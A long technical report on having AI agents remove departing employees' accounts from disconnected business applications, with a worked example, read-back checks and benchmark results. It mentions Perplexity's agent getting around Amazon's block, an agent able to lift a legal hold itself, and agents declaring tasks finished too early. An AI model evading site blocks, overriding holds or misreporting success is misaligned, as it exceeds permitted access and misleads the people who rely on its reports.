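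Redblock and Cerby both have an interest in making the problem look large. Redblock says 60–70% of applications are disconnected and Cerby says nearly half, although the survey Cerby paid for found 30%. Neither company's description gives an error rate, and AWS Marketplace has no customer reviews of Redblock's product. Independent comparisons are also scarce. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a paper on RPA and agents in healthcare, notes that earlier experiments mostly used generic settings such as news sites and online shops.

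Cerby is right that fixed steps have an advantage. A colleague can read a script before it runs, and a script that has worked for 50 leavers will very probably work for the next one if the page hasn't changed. If the application does change, the same steps may produce a different result.

Script and agent failures also need different checks. If a changed page breaks a script, every later removal is likely to go wrong in the same way, so checking one or two a day would reveal the fault. An agent that fails one time in 50 does so at scattered times, so a company would have to check every removal to find the failures. Fixed steps are safer mainly because people can test them in advance and find their failures with few checks.

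### Scripts that an agent writes

A company can have an agent work out the steps and a script repeat them. Recording and replaying work on a screen is older than language models. *EchoPath* (2026) cites Sikuli, which found buttons by matching pictures, and Ringer, which turned a person's demonstration on a web page into a script. Now a model can provide the demonstration and write the script.

*AutoRPA* (2026) describes one way to turn a recorded task into a reusable script. An agent first completes an example of the task on the screen. A second model replaces each fixed action with one that identifies its target by description, so a click at (1180, 412) might become a click on "More actions" in the row that contains a given email address. A third component turns the steps into a function that works for other people's accounts, and the agent helps repair any bugs. For account removal, a company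 could do all this on dummy accounts and have an administrator read the finished script before it runs on a real one.

*SkillDroid* (2026) reports that, in tests of a similar system, replaying saved scripts succeeded in all 79 rounds that used them, though this is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%. A script also stops when it meets a set condition, whereas 14% of the ordinary agent's failures came from the model declaring the task finished too early.

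If a step no longer fits the screen during replay, *SkillDroid* can skip it or ask the model to handle that step alone. Together, these measures spared 26 rounds a full and much slower restart with the model in charge. Skipping a step that closes an advertisement is harmless, but skipping one that checks the name in the dialog before confirming would be dangerous. For removals, it is safer for the script to stop at any mismatch and for the agent to propose a repair that a person approves before the script runs again. *EchoPath* similarly has set stages for promoting, repairing and retiring its saved programs.

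Agents can also save notes instead of code. When Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agent keep notes on what it had learned, its average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44 and its success rate rose from 73.6% to 77.0%. The model still chose every action, though, so notes don't make an agent's runs repeatable.

### Blocks, CAPTCHAs and terms of service

Many websites check for signs of automation, such as a connection from a data centre or clicks at very regular intervals. If a site detects these signs, it may block an agent that could otherwise operate its pages, or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software. Recorded scripts face the same checks. API calls usually avoid them, because the vendor built the API for programs. An old program on the company's own server is unlikely to have these checks, so the problem mostly affects applications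 that the company rents over the internet.

An agent that meets a CAPTCHA should hand over to a person. The agent might be able to solve it, but the site's owner put it there to keep programs out, and a removal process that relies on evading a block can stop working just when someone is dismissed. Blocks and workarounds can change quickly. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a barrier in August 2025 against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, and Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours.

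Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the best-known test of whether a website can keep out an agent sent by a customer. Amazon (2025) demanded in a letter that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents, as Amazon's conditions of use require. In March 2026 a district judge granted an injunction against the agent, but stays during the appeal prevented it from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

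On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian counterpart, because the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this is because Comet takes screenshots on the customer's machine, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

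Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, having just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its shop. Both moves rely on contract law.

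The ruling is mildly reassuring for a company that sends an agent into its own accounts. An administrator who directs an agent on the company's own machine is in much the same position as the shopper, and the ruling suggests that the agent's supplier is not breaking into anything. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the supplier might still be liable if the agent contacts the application directly from the supplier's servers, or if it has more autonomy.

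An application's terms still matter after the ruling, because the court left contract claims open and the company renting the application agreed to those terms. If they forbid automated use, the vendor could suspend the company's account regardless of the anti-hacking law. The decision is preliminary, comes from one American court and concerns a shop. A payroll vendor has no product recommendations for an agent to bypass, so it may have less reason to object than Amazon does. The sensible course is to read the contract, ask the vendor for written permission and have the agent identify itself.

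### Whether MCP will make screens unnecessary

Fewer agents would need to click through screens if vendors offered good tools for them. So far, the number of tools has been a poor guide to what an agent can do with them. The ServiceNow catalogue that Bechard and colleagues tested had 83 tools but none suitable for 210 of the 330 tasks. GitLab's had 81, and none could add a member to a project. ERPNext's had only seven, but they could create, read and update any type of record, and the agents using them came closest to matching the other two kinds of agent. These catalogues were free and publicly available, and a vendor could build better ones.

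A narrow catalogue of tools also limits an agent less than it appears to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent found no tool for the data it needed, so it used one of its tools to create a small program on the server and ran it. An agent's abilities depend on its account's permissions as well as its list of tools.

MCP will probably help most where an application has an API but no connection to the identity provider. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, usually passes requests on to an API. If an old accounting program has no API, somebody first has to build one or write a script that operates the screen. Vendors that charge extra for SCIM could also charge extra for agent tools. MCP should therefore reduce the number of applications that need a screen agent, but most of the oldest and most neglected ones will probably still need one.

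### Choosing a route

For each disconnected application, a company can work through these questions in order and stop at the first that settles the matter.

1. Do the application's owner and its contract allow automated changes? If not, a person should keep making them.
2. Can an API or a command disable the account and end its sessions? If so, use fixed code. An agent can write the code, but it doesn't need to be there when the code runs.
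3. If only the screen will do, are removals frequent and the pages stable? If so, have an agent write a script, test it on dummy accounts and make it stop at any mismatch.
4. Otherwise, use a live agent and have a person check each removal.

Simple arithmetic can answer the third question. Suppose a script takes *B* minutes to build and test and needs *f* repairs a year of *r* minutes each, while each removal by a live agent takes *s* minutes of someone's attention. With *n* leavers a year, and if the script runs unattended, it saves time in its first year when

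*B* + *f* × *r* < *n* × *s*

If a script takes an hour to build and needs four half-hour repairs a year, and each live run takes five minutes to supervise, the script saves time when more than 36 people leave a year. If it needs no repairs, it saves time when more than 12 leave.

The six leftover applications from the first section would need different methods. Fixed code can handle the project-tracking tool if its cheaper plan includes an API. The old accounting program is a good candidate for a script, because nobody has updated it for 20 years and its screens don't change. The warehouse system has only 30 users, too few leavers to justify writing a script, so it suits a live agent, as does the marketing team's design tool if its terms allow one. Payroll stays with its administrators for as long as its owners refuse to hand over control. The shared social-media login needs a new password,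 and a person may as well set it, since someone has to pass it on anyway.

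## Removing one person's access, step by step

Dana Whitlock, a buyer in purchasing, leaves the company at 5 p.m. on Friday. The identity provider disables the accounts it can reach, but these don't include her account in the invented 312-user application where the company keeps its supplier contracts. That application has its own passwords and no API, so an agent has to remove Dana's access through the administration pages.

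### What the request has to contain

Removing access starts with a request from someone authorized to make it. Trelica's *Offboard accounts from Google Workspace* recommends that a line manager confirm each departure first, because a mistyped date could lock out a current employee.

"Remove Dana Whitlock from the contracts system" leaves the agent to guess which Dana, which action, and what to do with Dana's work. A safer request would contain:

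- Dana's employee number (20718), work email address and department
- the time at which access should end
- the intended result, which is that Dana can no longer use any account in the application
- the colleague who takes over Dana's contracts, Helen Marsh
- what has to stay as it is, including other people's accounts, the wording of the contracts and at least one working administrator

The request should state the deadline because software defaults can be long. 1Password's *Application offboarding policies* describes a tool that creates a task for a staff member when it cannot remove an account automatically. By default, the tool treats the step as overdue only after 30 days, which is far too long for a leaver with administrator rights.

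### Two Danas and a private email address

The agent searches for "Whitlock" and gets three accounts. A search for "Dana" then turns up a fourth, with no surname.

| Record number | Name | Email address | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4127 | Dana Whitlock | dana.whitlock, company domain | Purchasing |
| 4218 | Dana Whitlock | dana.whitlock2, company domain | Legal |
| 3960 | Martin Whitlock | martin.whitlock, company domain | Finance |
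| 2875 | Dana W | danaw88, private webmail | (blank) |

The name doesn't distinguish the first two accounts. The department points to 4127, but people change departments without anyone updating the record. The work email address is better evidence, though companies sometimes reuse addresses. According to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, an administrator can give a deleted user's address to somebody else within 20 days. An agent that relies only on the email address in an old ticket could therefore remove the new holder's access.

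An employee number is the best identifier if the company never reuses one and the application stores it. If the profile page for record 4127 shows employee number 20718, as in the request, and the page for record 4218 shows a different number, then 4127 is the right account. From then on, the agent should refer to the account by its record number, because a name or address may change during the work. Microsoft's sample commands for Entra do the same. They look up a user by sign-in name, then use the ID of the record they found to disable the account.

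Record 2875 has no employee number. Dana may have opened the account before the company had a proper sign-up process, or it may belong to the Dana in Legal or to a supplier's Dana Wells. A similar name isn't enough to act on. If the account's mobile number matches the one in the leaver's personnel file, and the purchasing manager sent the original invitation, the agent has good reason to treat the account as the leaver's. If it finds neither, it should leave the account alone and ask the manager. In this example, the agent finds both.

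Search filters can also hide an account. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, tells administrators looking for a suspended user to clear all filters, because a filter for active users may leave that person out. An agent should clear them too, since someone could later restore a suspended account that the agent missed.

A private address may also limit what the company can do. Atlassian's *Deactivate a managed account* explains that an organisation can deactivate or delete only the accounts it manages. For any other account, it can suspend or remove the person's access to the organisation, but the person can still use the account elsewhere.

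### What each action does

Applications offer several ways to take access away, and their effects differ more than their names suggest.

| Action | Usual effect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Blocks access for now and keeps the account | Easy to reverse, usually with the same roles and groups |
| Deactivate | Closes the account but keeps its history | Usually reversible, though some settings may be lost |
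| Delete | Removes the account and often the data it owns | Permanent after any grace period |
| Remove from a group | Takes away the rights that came from that group | Reversible by adding the person back |
| Remove a licence | Frees a paid seat, but may leave the account enabled | Reversible, sometimes without anyone intending it |

Vendors use the word "suspend" differently. 1Password defines suspension as blocking sign-in while the company keeps paying for the account, and deactivation as blocking sign-in without further payment. Atlassian's *Remove user or suspend their access* states that a suspended user costs nothing. Google charges for suspended accounts, according to Patronum, which sells tools for managing them. An agent should therefore choose an option based on the effect described in the application's own documentation.

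Atlassian's options for removing access differ in their effects and in how easily they can be reversed. If an administrator suspends someone and later restores access, the person's roles and groups come back. Someone who was removed needs a new invitation and has to be assigned roles again. Deactivating a managed account locks its owner out of every organisation that uses Atlassian, and Atlassian emails the owner about it. Atlassian tells developers that deletion becomes permanent after 14 days.

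Deactivating an account in Slack, the workplace messaging service, signs the person out on all devices, keeps their messages and files, and sends no notification, according to Slack's *Deactivate a member's account*. Administrators can reverse this, but according to Slack's *Reactivate a member's account*, people reinstated after removal from a workspace do not return to their old channels.

The word "remove" is particularly risky in Google Workspace, Google's office software, because the result depends on how the company signed up. If it verified its internet domain, an administrator can delete a leaver's account and has 20 days to restore it. If it verified only an email address, the administrator gets a "Remove user" option. Choosing it converts the account into a personal one, so an agent could complete the removal correctly and still leave the former employee with any company files that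 nobody had transferred.

Removing a licence is an unreliable way to end access. *How to Restore User Access in Atlassian Without Losing Work*, published by resolution, explains that removing someone's access to an Atlassian product frees the seat but does not disable the account. Under some settings, the person automatically regains access to the product at the next sign-in.

Removing someone from a group can be just as weak, but it may be the only way to remove their access. At the University of Michigan, groups managed outside Slack control who belongs to some workspaces. The university's *Slack* (2022) tells administrators that the deactivate option may be missing there, and that they have to remove the person from the group instead. An agent that can't find the right option should report this rather than choose the most similar one on the menu.

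The agent should deactivate both of Dana's accounts rather than delete them, because deactivation keeps Dana's name on old contracts and the company can reverse it if the agent has picked the wrong person. Some applications don't offer deletion at all. In Tracker, a program for legal work, administrators can only deactivate users because deletion would lose important data, according to Thomson Reuters' *Deactivate Users*.

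### Dana's contracts and the order of the steps

Dana's main account owns 41 contracts, has three approvals waiting, and is one of the application's two administrator accounts. It also sends a weekly export of all contracts to the private webmail address.

Security and record-keeping require the steps to be done in different orders. A company that fears sabotage wants to block the account immediately. Muneeb Akhter, for example, issued commands for 56 minutes after he was dismissed. But some applications don't let an administrator block an account until someone else has taken over its work. In Tracker, nobody can deactivate the lead on a legal matter before naming a replacement.

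Applications of the same type can allow different orders. Infor's *Activating or Deactivating a User Login*, for a customer-records program, tells administrators to reassign a user's customers before deactivating the login, because the transfer works only while the user is active. *Reassigning records and disabling users*, the equivalent page for Sage CRM, allows administrators to reassign records after disabling the user. An agent that applies one program's order to the other will either get stuck or leave access open longer than necessary.

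In Salesforce, another program for customer records, an administrator can freeze an account. Okta describes this as a way to prevent sign-in while someone works through the steps needed to deactivate the account. Where an application has a reversible block like this, the safest order is to apply the block first, then transfer the person's work, and close or delete the account last.

The order of steps matters most when deleting an account, because data that nobody has moved may be lost. After a 20-day period for restoring the account, Google permanently deletes Gmail messages and files that only the departing user owned. Since early 2026 it has also deleted the user's secondary calendars, including group calendars that colleagues may rely on. If an administrator requests a file transfer as part of the deletion, Google suspends the account until the transfer finishes, and cancels the deletion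 if the transfer fails. The account may therefore still exist after the agent has correctly clicked "Delete User".

The agent should stop if the user is under a legal hold. Google won't delete a user whose data the company has to preserve for a lawsuit until an administrator lifts the hold. An agent with sufficient rights might lift the hold itself to finish the deletion. It should instead leave the account suspended and tell the person who made the request.

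Because Dana is an administrator, the agent should first confirm that another administrator still works at the company and can sign in. The page may show two administrators even though the other one left last year. If the agent removes the last working administrator, nobody may be able to open the pages needed to appoint another. Some vendors guard against this. Slack doesn't let anyone deactivate a workspace's Primary Owner until that person transfers ownership, and Google doesn't let administrators delete their own accounts. An old contracts application may have no such protection.

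The agent should also remove Dana's administrator role before deactivating the account. Otherwise, according to Patronum's advice for Google accounts, reactivating the account later would restore the old privileges.

If an application uses the identity provider, someone should deal with the central account first. Atlassian warns that an Atlassian account might become active again automatically if a company deletes it but leaves the person in its identity provider.

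### Making the change

The contracts application allows transfers from deactivated accounts, so the agent can block access before it moves anything. The steps are:

1. Confirm that the other administrator can sign in.
2. Open record 4127 on its own page and compare its record number, employee number and email address with the request.
3. Remove the administrator role, then deactivate the account.
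4. Press "Sign out of all devices" on the same page.
5. Deactivate record 2875 and sign it out in the same way.
6. Transfer the 41 contracts and three approvals to Helen Marsh.
7. Cancel the weekly export.

Opening the record's own page keeps the agent from clicking the wrong row if the list re-sorts. The agent signs Dana out after deactivating the account, because Dana could sign back in if the account still worked. If the transfer page shows 43 contracts instead of 41, the agent should stop and find out why.

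### Why a disabled account may still work

After Dana signs in, the application gives the browser a session token and accepts it in place of the password. If the application checks an account's status only at sign-in, a window Dana opened on Friday morning may keep working after 5 p.m.

An identity provider can't always end a person's access to an application immediately. Microsoft explains that a person who signs in to a web application through Entra receives two session tokens, one from Entra and one from the application. Entra can't directly revoke the application's token. While that token is valid, the application may never send the person back to Entra, so it may not detect that the company has disabled the central account.

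Desktop and mobile programs, and some web applications, use an access token and a refresh token. The access token gives the program access to one service for a short time, and the refresh token lets the program get a new access token without another sign-in. Once an administrator disables the account and revokes the refresh tokens, the program can't get new access tokens, but the last one it received usually works until it expires.

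Microsoft recommends disabling the user, revoking the refresh tokens and then disabling the user's devices. The delays that follow depend on the application:

| Situation | Delay that Microsoft states |
|---|---|
| The application relies on access tokens | Until the token expires, by default one hour after issue |
| The application issues its own session token | Until that token expires, unless the application ends it sooner |
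| Entra passes the disabled status to the application | Entra typically runs this update every 20 to 40 minutes |
| The service supports continuous access evaluation | Close to immediate, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator only changes the person's groups | Up to one day in services such as Exchange and SharePoint |

Continuous access evaluation lets Entra signal a service to stop accepting a user's tokens before they expire. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists Exchange, Teams and SharePoint as the first services to use it. The method doesn't cover guest accounts, and someone editing a shared document may keep access until they close it.

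Because the service no longer relies on expiry, these tokens can last up to 28 hours, and they are safe only if the message to reject them arrives. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime as 60 to 90 minutes and cautions that a longer one isn't necessarily better.

Ordinary access tokens sometimes stop working sooner than the table shows. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Fabian Bader's tests of 15 scenarios on Microsoft Graph, the main API for Microsoft's cloud services. In some, including disabling and deleting the account, ordinary tokens also stopped working early. Bader measured each scenario only once, so a company should still plan for the full hour.

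Delays also affect people whose accounts an agent disables by mistake. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables an account straight after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the agent had disabled the account of the Dana in Legal, she could have been without email for more than half an hour after someone noticed and re-enabled it.

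Credentials other than tokens can also outlast an account. One is an API key, a long secret that lets a program use an API without signing in. Another is an incoming webhook, a web address to which a program can send messages. When an administrator deactivates a Slack member, Slack revokes that member's API tokens but leaves incoming webhooks active, so a leaver who kept the address might still be able to post. The contracts application has no API keys, but Dana's weekly export would similarly keep sending contracts to the private address.

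People also grant other applications access to their accounts, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without knowing the password. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, which covers connections to the company's AI agent tools, warns that removing a user from the identity provider doesn't revoke that user's connections. Administrators have to revoke them by hand when someone leaves.

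Suspending an account may only pause its OAuth grants, which give other apps access to it. Nudge Security, which sells software for this work, reports that some grants on a suspended Google account start working again when an administrator restores the account. When an employee leaves, Google advises companies to revoke the person's OAuth tokens, reset their sign-in cookies, and remove their security keys, app passwords and recovery details.

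As an administrator, Dana may also know the password for the application's built-in "admin" login, which several people share for emergencies, so someone has to change it. Record 2875 presents a similar problem because it is a local account. Its password exists only in the application, so changes in the company's identity provider won't affect it.

Dana's access ends only when the last of these credentials stops working. If credential *i* lasts for a time *t*ᵢ after deactivation, the total exposure is

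*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose a session in the contracts application can last 14 days. Even if the account is deactivated within a minute, the person can keep access for up to 14 days if the application doesn't end open sessions. They can also log in with the shared "admin" password until someone changes it.

A company can test its application with a dummy account before anyone leaves. An administrator creates the account, signs in to it in another browser, deactivates it, and checks how long the other browser keeps working. The same test shows whether "Sign out of all devices" signs out the other browser.

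### The read-back check

In a read-back check, the agent or a separate checker reads the application's state again after the change, because the agent's report of success may be wrong.

The checker should reload the page first, because the old one may show what the agent entered rather than what the application saved. Some changes also take time. Okta's *Deactivate and delete user accounts* notes that deactivation runs in the background and can take a while when it affects many users. If the record still shows the old status, the checker should wait and look again before anyone repeats the action.

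The checker then compares the application with the request:

- Records 4127 and 2875 are deactivated, and neither has an administrator role.
- Record 4218, which belongs to the Dana in Legal, is still active.
- Dana owns no contracts, and Helen Marsh owns 41 more than before.
- The number of active users has fallen by exactly two.
- One administrator remains and can sign in.

The count can reveal a mistake in an account that nobody thought to inspect. It isn't enough by itself, because deactivating the wrong Dana would lower it by the same amount.

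A status label may not show whether someone still has access. According to Atlassian's *Revoke user access to your organization*, users who aren't suspended count as active even if they have no access to any application. A checker that looked only for the word "active" could therefore report a failed removal after the person had lost application access. In another program, "inactive" might mean only that someone hasn't signed in for 90 days. Testing with the dummy account can show what each label means.

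Next, the checker looks for other ways the person could still get in. It opens the list of current sessions if there is one, searches again by phone number and private address, and looks for unused invitations, scheduled exports and connected applications. It should repeat the status check the next day, because some systems can restore access automatically. Atlassian notes that this can happen when a suspended user is added to a synchronised group.

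The evidence should let an auditor follow the removal from request to result without relying on the agent's own report. That requires the request, the approver's name, the identifiers used to confirm each match, and views of both records before and after the change. Each view should show the record number, status, date and time. The application's own log entry is stronger evidence, because the application writes it when it makes the change. If an old program keeps no log, a full user list exported the next day is a reasonable substitute.

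The record should also state what still has to be done. "Both accounts deactivated at 17:04, admin password not yet changed" is more useful to an auditor than "complete", and anyone reading it can see what to do next.

### Checking results with a task contract

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system called TaskVM around this kind of check. It represents a task as a contract with three parts. The desired state *D* is what should become true, the preservation scope *P* is what must stay the same, and the observed state *O* is what the applications currently show. The task succeeds only if

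*O* ⊨ *D* and *O* ⊨ *P*

where ⊨ means "satisfies". For Dana, *D* includes the two deactivated accounts and *P* includes the active account in Legal. An agent that deactivated all three would satisfy *D* but fail the task.

One model carries out the actions, and a separate model call verifies the result. The verifier is given fresh screenshots but not the first model's reasoning. It also checks for evidence that the change happened during the task, so that a condition that was already true isn't counted as the agent's work.

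TaskVM sorts actions by how fully it can undo them. A reversible action leaves no trace once undone, such as clearing a tick box before submitting a form. A compensatable action has effects that a later action can offset, such as a mistaken message that someone follows with a correction. An irreversible action can't be undone, and the system labels it irreversible instead of showing an undo button that wouldn't work. By these definitions, deactivating the wrong Atlassian user is compensatable, since an administrator can reactivate the account but can't recall the email telling the user about the deactivation.

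Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with an ordinary screen agent and with an agent that planned first. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol on 36 tasks in simulated office, social and content applications. Some tasks included a change of instructions, a conflicting edit or a request to undo something.

| Measure | TaskVM | Ordinary agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
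| Average share of conditions met | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Requested restorations completed | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

TaskVM's advantage in completed tasks is too small to rely on. It completed six tasks that the ordinary agent failed, and failed three that the ordinary agent completed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The restoration result is clearer but less surprising, because the other agents had no command for restoring an earlier state.

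The failures matter for account work. No system fully passed any of the three tasks with an irreversible action or the three that spanned several applications in a set pattern. In a separate round, only the ordinary agent succeeded on three tasks involving easily confused items or a changed target. Choosing between two Danas is that kind of problem. If the contract names the wrong account, a verifier can't correct it.

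TaskVM also withholds internal identifiers from its models unless they appear on the screen. This prevents the models from using information that a human operator couldn't see, but it could also hide the record number that distinguishes two accounts. A company using this design to remove accounts would need to choose an application that displays such a number or relax the rule.

In a study with 37 people, mostly students and researchers, Yang and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback, while two attempted a rollback through chat.

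However, their interventions succeeded by the end of the task equally often with both, in 18 of 35 scored cases. The study therefore shows that people felt more in control, but not that they corrected the agent's mistakes more often.

The verifier used the same model as the agent that acted, so both could misread a screen in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that separating them doesn't rule this out. They also point out that a change shown on screen doesn't prove that the system behind it has processed the change. For access removal, the application's log and a test with a dummy account can supply evidence that a screenshot can't.

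### Where each step can go wrong

| Step | Likely error | Consequence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | The leaving date is wrong | A current employee loses access | The line manager confirms the departure |
| Find the account | The agent picks a namesake or misses a private address | The wrong person loses access, or the leaver keeps it | Match the employee number, clear filters and search by other identifiers |
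| Choose the action | The agent relies on a label such as "remove" | Access returns, or the leaver keeps company files | Read what the action does in that application |
| Transfer ownership | The agent deletes the account first or removes the last administrator | Data disappears, or nobody can manage accounts | Count owned items and confirm that another administrator can sign in |
| Make the change | The agent acts on another record | A colleague loses access | Compare the record number before confirming |
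| End other credentials | A session, export or shared password survives | The leaver can still read contracts | Go through each credential and test a dummy account |
| Read the result back | The checker trusts an old page or a success message | A failed removal counts as complete | Reload the record and look again the next day |
| Save the evidence | The agent keeps only its own closing message | An auditor can't confirm the removal | Keep the approval, both views of each record and the application's log |

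## How often agents complete administrative tasks

The more often an agent makes mistakes, the more its access removals need checking. None of the tests described here covers the whole job, from finding a departing user's accounts to confirming that their open sessions have ended. The closest tests use business software, and some of them include permission settings. General computer-use tests are less similar to the job but have scores for newer models.

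### Tests in business software

*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine agents on 300 tasks in test copies of Salesforce, a program for customer records. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, interviewed administrators, sales staff and other users about their work. They used the interviews to write 60 types of task for three roles (platform administrator, sales and customer service), with five versions of each. After each attempt, a program compared Salesforce's records and settings, or the agent's answer, with the intended result.

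Several of the administrator's tasks resemble access work. In one, the agent sets who can see a type of record by default, inside and outside the company. In another, it adds a field that only marketing users may see. In a third, it answers whether someone with a particular set of permissions could delete records. One task, setting up a sales territory, takes a person 31 steps across eight pages. None of the published examples involves removing a user. The scores combine all three roles, so they don't show whether agents were better or worse at administration than at the other two roles' tasks.

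| Agent | What it saw | Success | Success with demonstrations | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Marked screenshots and page elements | 51% | 54% | 19 minutes | $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Marked screenshots and page elements | 35% | 46% | 11 minutes | $1.16 |
| Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5 | Screenshots | 39% | 40% | 25 minutes | $1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots | 27% | 48% | 8 minutes | $1.44 |
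| OpenAI's computer-use model | Screenshots | 16% | 29% | 6 minutes | $0.59 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Screenshots | 1% | 5% | 20 minutes | Not given |

The times and costs are for runs without demonstrations. The best agent completed about half the tasks, using code that the researchers had rewritten to list a page's elements. The standard version missed some of Salesforce's buttons, which made many tasks impossible. A company might not be able to do this work itself, and one with six disconnected applications might have to do something similar for each. An agent that uses only screenshots doesn't need this preparation.

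For the runs with demonstrations, the researchers recorded people doing each type of task and condensed the recordings into short written plans. Each agent received two plans, sometimes including one for its exact task. With these plans, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from screenshots rose from 27% to 48%. The two rounds don't seem to have covered quite the same tasks, however, so the real gain was smaller. On matching tasks, the number of successes rose by 60% when the agent had the exact plan and by 44% when it had only similar ones. Both are large improvements for a page of instructions, and they fit Liu and colleagues' finding that written procedures helped weak agents more than any other change to the interface.

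UiPath, which sells RPA software and agents, published a broader test in November 2025. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) contains 136 simple tasks and 90 complex ones. The simple tasks cover individual controls in many variations, including 20 kinds of date picker. In the complex tasks, agents must copy information between documents and forms or work in imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and other business systems.

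The five models completed 67–85% of the simple tasks and 9–19% of the complex ones. People who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. The agents therefore reached 68–87% of human performance on simple tasks and 15–32% on complex ones. For access removal, 61.2% is a low standard because an application's regular administrator would already know its pages.

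Cristescu and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from basic limits in how agents remember and plan that better training or instructions would not remove. They point to a similar drop in WorkArena++, a set of 682 tasks on ServiceNow. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 42.7% of single actions such as filling in a form. It completed 3% of longer tasks that came with step-by-step instructions, and none of those that arrived as tickets and required it to look up the company's procedures. People completed 93.9%. A ticket that reads "Offboard Dana Whitlock according to policy" would likewise require an agent to look up the company's procedures.

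All these scores are out of date. Bechard and colleagues used 33 types of ServiceNow task. The original WorkArena also has 33, and the two sets are probably the same or nearly so. In 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 with both a browser and a terminal completed 83.0% of Bechard and colleagues' tasks, about twice GPT-4o's score on single actions. This improvement doesn't show whether newer models can handle the ticket-based tasks, but recent results on other long tasks are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

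### General computer use

OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the 2024 OSWorld test, on which people completed about 72% of tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the test's maintainers had verified by 7 August 2026. The best agent, which could write code as well as click, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without writing code.

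An agent first scored above the human figure in December 2025, when a system that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them reached 72.6%. By February 2026, an agent had passed the human figure with a single attempt per task. Both comparisons are loose because the human figure comes from the original version of the test.

Some of the agents in the Salesforce study also have verified OSWorld scores. The following figures allow 50 steps per task in both tests.

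| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2.5 | 54% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 27% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 31% | 16% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 28% | 1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27% | 3% |

Agent-S2.5 used a different underlying model in each test, so its row is only roughly comparable. The last three agents had almost the same OSWorld score, but OpenAI's model completed 16% of the Salesforce tasks and the two small models almost none. A company that chose a small model for its OSWorld score could therefore find that it does very poorly on administration pages. Newer models, with OSWorld scores near 86%, would very probably do much better on the Salesforce tasks than any agent in the table, but the table doesn't show how much better.

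*OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026, is much harder. It has 108 workflows, and a program checks the final state of each against an average of 27 conditions. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, met all the conditions in 20.6% of workflows. With partial credit for the conditions it met, its average score was 54.8%.

Steel.dev, which keeps a list of results on the test, records rapid gains since then.

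| System | Partial score | Binary score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The test's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the test |
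| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The last row has the highest scores on both measures but is the hardest to compare with the others. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the company changed both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's figure omits every task that needs the internet. Few outsiders have checked these results. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the test's official list had not changed since 25 June, so most later figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Steel.dev lists no score for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

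Snorkel AI ran Claude Opus 5 with the same 500-step limit that the test's developers had used for Opus 4.8, and Opus 5's binary score was about 11 points higher. Both models work in the same loop of screenshots and actions, so better models can overcome at least part of the weakness on long tasks that Cristescu and colleagues described.

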